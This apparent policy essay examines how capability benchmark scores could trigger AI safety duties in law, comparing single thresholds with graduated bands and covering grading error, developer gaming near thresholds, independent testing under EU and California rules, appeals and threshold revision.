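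*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) addresses the upper tier. It combines four benchmarks, with weights from principal component analysis.

| Benchmark | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | Hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| MATH-level-5 | Competition mathematics | 2.30 |
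| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

Each of the four results is a fraction from 0 to 1. The regulator multiplies each result by its weight, adds the products and subtracts 5.25, so perfect results give a score of 4.90. The regulator then sets the threshold at the score of a model it considers borderline. If that model is GPT-4o, the threshold is 0.99. This is a sensible way to set a threshold because "at least as capable as GPT-4o" is easier for a legislator to understand than 0.99.

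To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would stop testing any model that does poorly on an early benchmark. In their illustration, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is exempt at once. This creates a loophole, because a developer would need to lose marks on only one test to gain the exemption. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro and 90% on the other three benchmarks would score 3.21, far above the line, but nobody would calculate the total.

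### An early scheme with bands

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) uses bands instead of a single definition of AGI. "Emerging" systems are roughly as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" systems start at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. Aguilera Briones notes that the scheme classed the language models of the time as "Emerging AGI" and reserved "Competent AGI" for what most people had previously meant by AGI.

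The scheme rates breadth separately from performance, so a chess engine is rated superhuman but narrow, while a chatbot can be general but only "Emerging". This is useful for a safety law because a system with one exceptional ability keeps its high performance rating. The same system would get very few points in the AGI Score. A legislature could attach duties to "Virtuoso" hacking ability, however narrow the system.

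But the 2023 paper didn't include a set of tests, so a regulator would have had to decide how to measure each level. The bands are also wide. "Competent" runs from the median to the 90th percentile, so a system could improve a great deal without moving up a band. DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, instead reports a percentile for each faculty. This gives a regulator more detail, but the regulator would have to set the boundaries itself.

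### One model under two rules

Suppose the model at 78% has a standard error of three points. Under the first rule, all duties begin at 80% and cost $10 million a year. Under the second, duties cost $1 million a year from 60%, $4 million from 75% and $10 million from 90%. The table assumes, as before, that errors follow a bell curve and that the regulator knows nothing else about the model.

| | One line at 80% | Bands at 60%, 75% and 90% |
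|---|---|---|
| Duties at 78% | None | $4 million a year |
| Chance that the true score is across the nearest boundary | 25% (above 80%) | 16% (below 75%) |
| Cost of that mistake | $10 million of missing safeguards | $3 million of unnecessary ones |
| Chance that a second, independent grading would change the duties | 32% | 24% |

The bands do better here partly because 78% happens to be slightly further from the band edge at 75% than from the single cut-off at 80%. For a model at 76%, the single cut-off would be wrong 9% of the time and the bands 37%.

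Comparing the rules over many models is fairer. If 1,000 models had true scores spread evenly from 50% to 100%, and the standard error were three points, graders would put about 48 of them on the wrong side of any given boundary.

- **One line:** 48 mistakes of $10 million each, or $480 million.
- **Three bands:** 48 mistakes of $1 million, 48 of $3 million and 48 of $6 million, or $480 million.

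The totals are equal because the three steps add up to the same $10 million. So bands don't reduce the overall cost of misclassification, at least if a dollar of missing safeguards counts the same as a dollar of unnecessary ones. Bands replace a few large mistakes with three times as many smaller ones.

That trade is worthwhile if large mistakes do disproportionate harm. A model subject to no safeguards may be much more than twice as dangerous as one subject to half of them, and a $10 million cost could close a start-up that would survive a $3 million one.

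Graduated bands are a worse choice if each dispute is expensive regardless of how much is at stake. If developers contest every score within five points of a boundary, the single cut-off produces 200 disputes among the 1,000 models and the bands produce 600. The actual number under the bands would be lower, because few developers would hire lawyers to avoid the $1 million band, but the regulator would still have three boundaries to defend.

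### Stopping just below a boundary

Under the single line, a developer whose model would score 81% can save $10 million a year by lowering the score two points. Under the bands, it would save nothing by doing so, because 79% and 81% are in the same band. The largest saving under the bands is $6 million, for a model just above 90%. Bands therefore weaken the incentive to hold a model back, but they create it at more thresholds.

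A developer could easily lose two points on the AGI Score by leaving out rhythm and musical judgement, which are worth one point each and which hardly any business customer would miss. A developer that stopped at 79% by leaving out a dangerous ability would be doing what the law intended, but the easiest abilities to leave out are harmless.

Burden and colleagues acknowledge that developers could game small differences near a threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to restrain them, since a low benchmark result makes a product look weak. That argument applies to skills customers care about, such as programming or mathematics, but not to a sense of rhythm. Their other proposals are stronger. They would forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise the result or to lower it. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the methods the developer said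 it had used, the regulator's result would replace the developer's.

### When one line is better, and when bands are

A single cut-off is easier to enforce than graduated bands because everyone knows that disputes will be about models scoring near it. If the cut-off is 80%, a regulator can concentrate its money on models that score between 75% and 85% and grade each one four times. If the errors are independent, this reduces the standard error from 3 points to 1.5. For a model that still averages 78%, the chance that its true score is over 80% falls from 25% to 9%. With three boundaries, the regulator would have to do this for three times as many models.

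A single cut-off also suits a rule with only one consequence, such as the ban in the Sanders–Casar bill. A company can't be partly banned, and anyone who could go to prison for breaking a law should be able to find out exactly what it forbids.

Most safety duties can be imposed in stages, and graduated bands let a legislature match them to a model's score. The developer of a model at 60% might only have to register and report incidents. At 75% it might also need independent testing and better security, and at 90% the regulator's approval before release. The early duties are light enough to impose on many harmless models, and they give the regulator and the developer experience dealing with each other before a model reaches 90%.

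Graduated bands give warning only if scores rise gradually. A new kind of memory and better perception could together add about 20 points in one release. That is more than the width of the middle band, so a model could go from 74% to 94% without its developer ever being subject to the middle band's duties. The lowest band should therefore require developers to tell the regulator what they expect their next model to score, much as the European rule requires notice once a company learns that it will cross the threshold.

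There is little reason to have more bands than distinct sets of duties. If a regulator would treat models at 65% and 75% the same way, a boundary between them would serve no purpose and could cause legal disputes.

### A score that measures the wrong thing

Graduated bands don't help if a higher score doesn't mean a more dangerous model. Of the two models described earlier, the text-only one scores 60% and is a skilled hacker, but the evenly balanced one scores 80% and is not. The first model's developer would have to file reports, while the second's would have to pay for testing and security. Ten bands would sort models more finely by general ability but would still place the less dangerous of these two higher.

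In European law, the Commission's recital says that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Hobbhahn and colleagues claim only to measure capability, and they leave open whether their score is suitable for classifying models by systemic risk.

A statute can limit the damage by letting other evidence override the score in either direction. A model that shows a dangerous ability in a direct test would go into the top band whatever its total score, just as the Commission can already designate a model below the compute line. A developer could use direct tests to show that its model belongs in a lower band. The score would then determine only the model's starting band and who has to prove that it belongs in another.

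### Who scores the model, and when

Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed two California bills that support independent grading of AI systems. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced further recommendations in November. Under these, the state rather than the companies would set baseline safety standards, and developers would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The recommendations aren't law yet.

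The EU has more detailed rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand the same access to a model as the company's own employees have, including its weights. The company must not put technical obstacles in the way, and the Commission can make it switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. With this access, graders could turn on a model's memory, choose its reasoning effort and look for abilities that the developer had disabled.

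When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider the expert's ownership, staff and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably necessary because many of the people who can test a frontier model have worked with a frontier developer. A company can object to an expert who lacks independence.

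Duties are harder to time with a score than with compute. SB 53 applies to a developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. A score comes only after training, so a law needs an earlier event to trigger the scoring, and compute is the obvious choice. The law could require a developer that crosses 10²⁶ operations to have the model scored before releasing it or using it widely inside the company, and again after any substantial change to the model.

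### Appeals

A developer that disputes its score will want to see the graders' marks, the model's answers and the questions, but the regulator will want to keep the questions secret to reuse them. The EU's procedure for fining AI companies offers a compromise. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can see the full file under strict confidentiality terms, while the company gets a version without other parties' secrets. The company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. Three weeks may be enough to point out a marking mistake, but would be tight for regrading all 47 abilities.

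A statute also has to say whether duties apply during an appeal. Reporting and security duties probably should, because a few unnecessary months of either do little harm and a long appeal could otherwise outlast the model's commercial life. A ban is harder to reverse in practice. The European Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and it initially finds that the company broke the law.

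Repeated appeals are a further risk. Suppose a model's true score is 82%, the cut-off is 80% and the standard error is three points. Each new grading has about a 25% chance of falling below the cut-off. If the developer could request one every six months and keep the lowest score, it would have a 69% chance of escaping the duties within two years.

The AI Act partly addresses this problem. A company whose model the Commission has designated must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and its request must give new reasons that arose after the decision. A score that changed by chance when the model was graded again would not count as a new reason. A law based on a score could also average any new score with the earlier ones instead of replacing them.

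### Moving the line, and dropping below it

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. They thought that one of their four benchmarks, HumanEval, might already be saturated in May 2025. A legislature can't work at that speed. California's Department of Technology only makes recommendations to the legislature, which decides whether to act on them. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks itself when technical progress makes this necessary. That is quicker in theory, but the official text of July 2026 still has the original threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

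A legislature can reasonably let the regulator replace a worn-out test, provided the regulator converts the threshold as it would for a new edition of an index. But the legislature should itself decide how capable a model must be before duties apply, because that is a political choice. Aguilera Briones uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for a public institution's ability to contest, certify and revise a definition it has taken from elsewhere. A legislature would give up that ability if its statute simply referred to "the AGI Score as its authors publish it".

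When a regulator raises the line, some models drop below it. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept this because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and newer models eventually overtake older ones. This makes sense for duties meant to keep the government informed about the frontier, but less sense for duties that exist because a model can do something dangerous. A model that can build an attack on a web browser this year will still be able to do so in 2028, even if 50 newer models are better at it. Duties to secure the model's weights and report incidents should therefore depend on a fixed line or a direct test, and continue until the developer can show that the danger has passed.

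A model can also drop below a score cut-off because a later grading happens to be lower. A compute cut-off doesn't have this problem, because the compute already used to train a model can't decrease. If a model's true level were exactly 80% and the cut-off were also 80%, its duties would start or stop about half the time at each grading. A lower cut-off for ending duties would prevent most of these changes. If duties began at 80% and ended only below 75%, the same model would have about a 5% chance of losing them at any one grading. Requiring two low results in a row would reduce that to about 0.25%.
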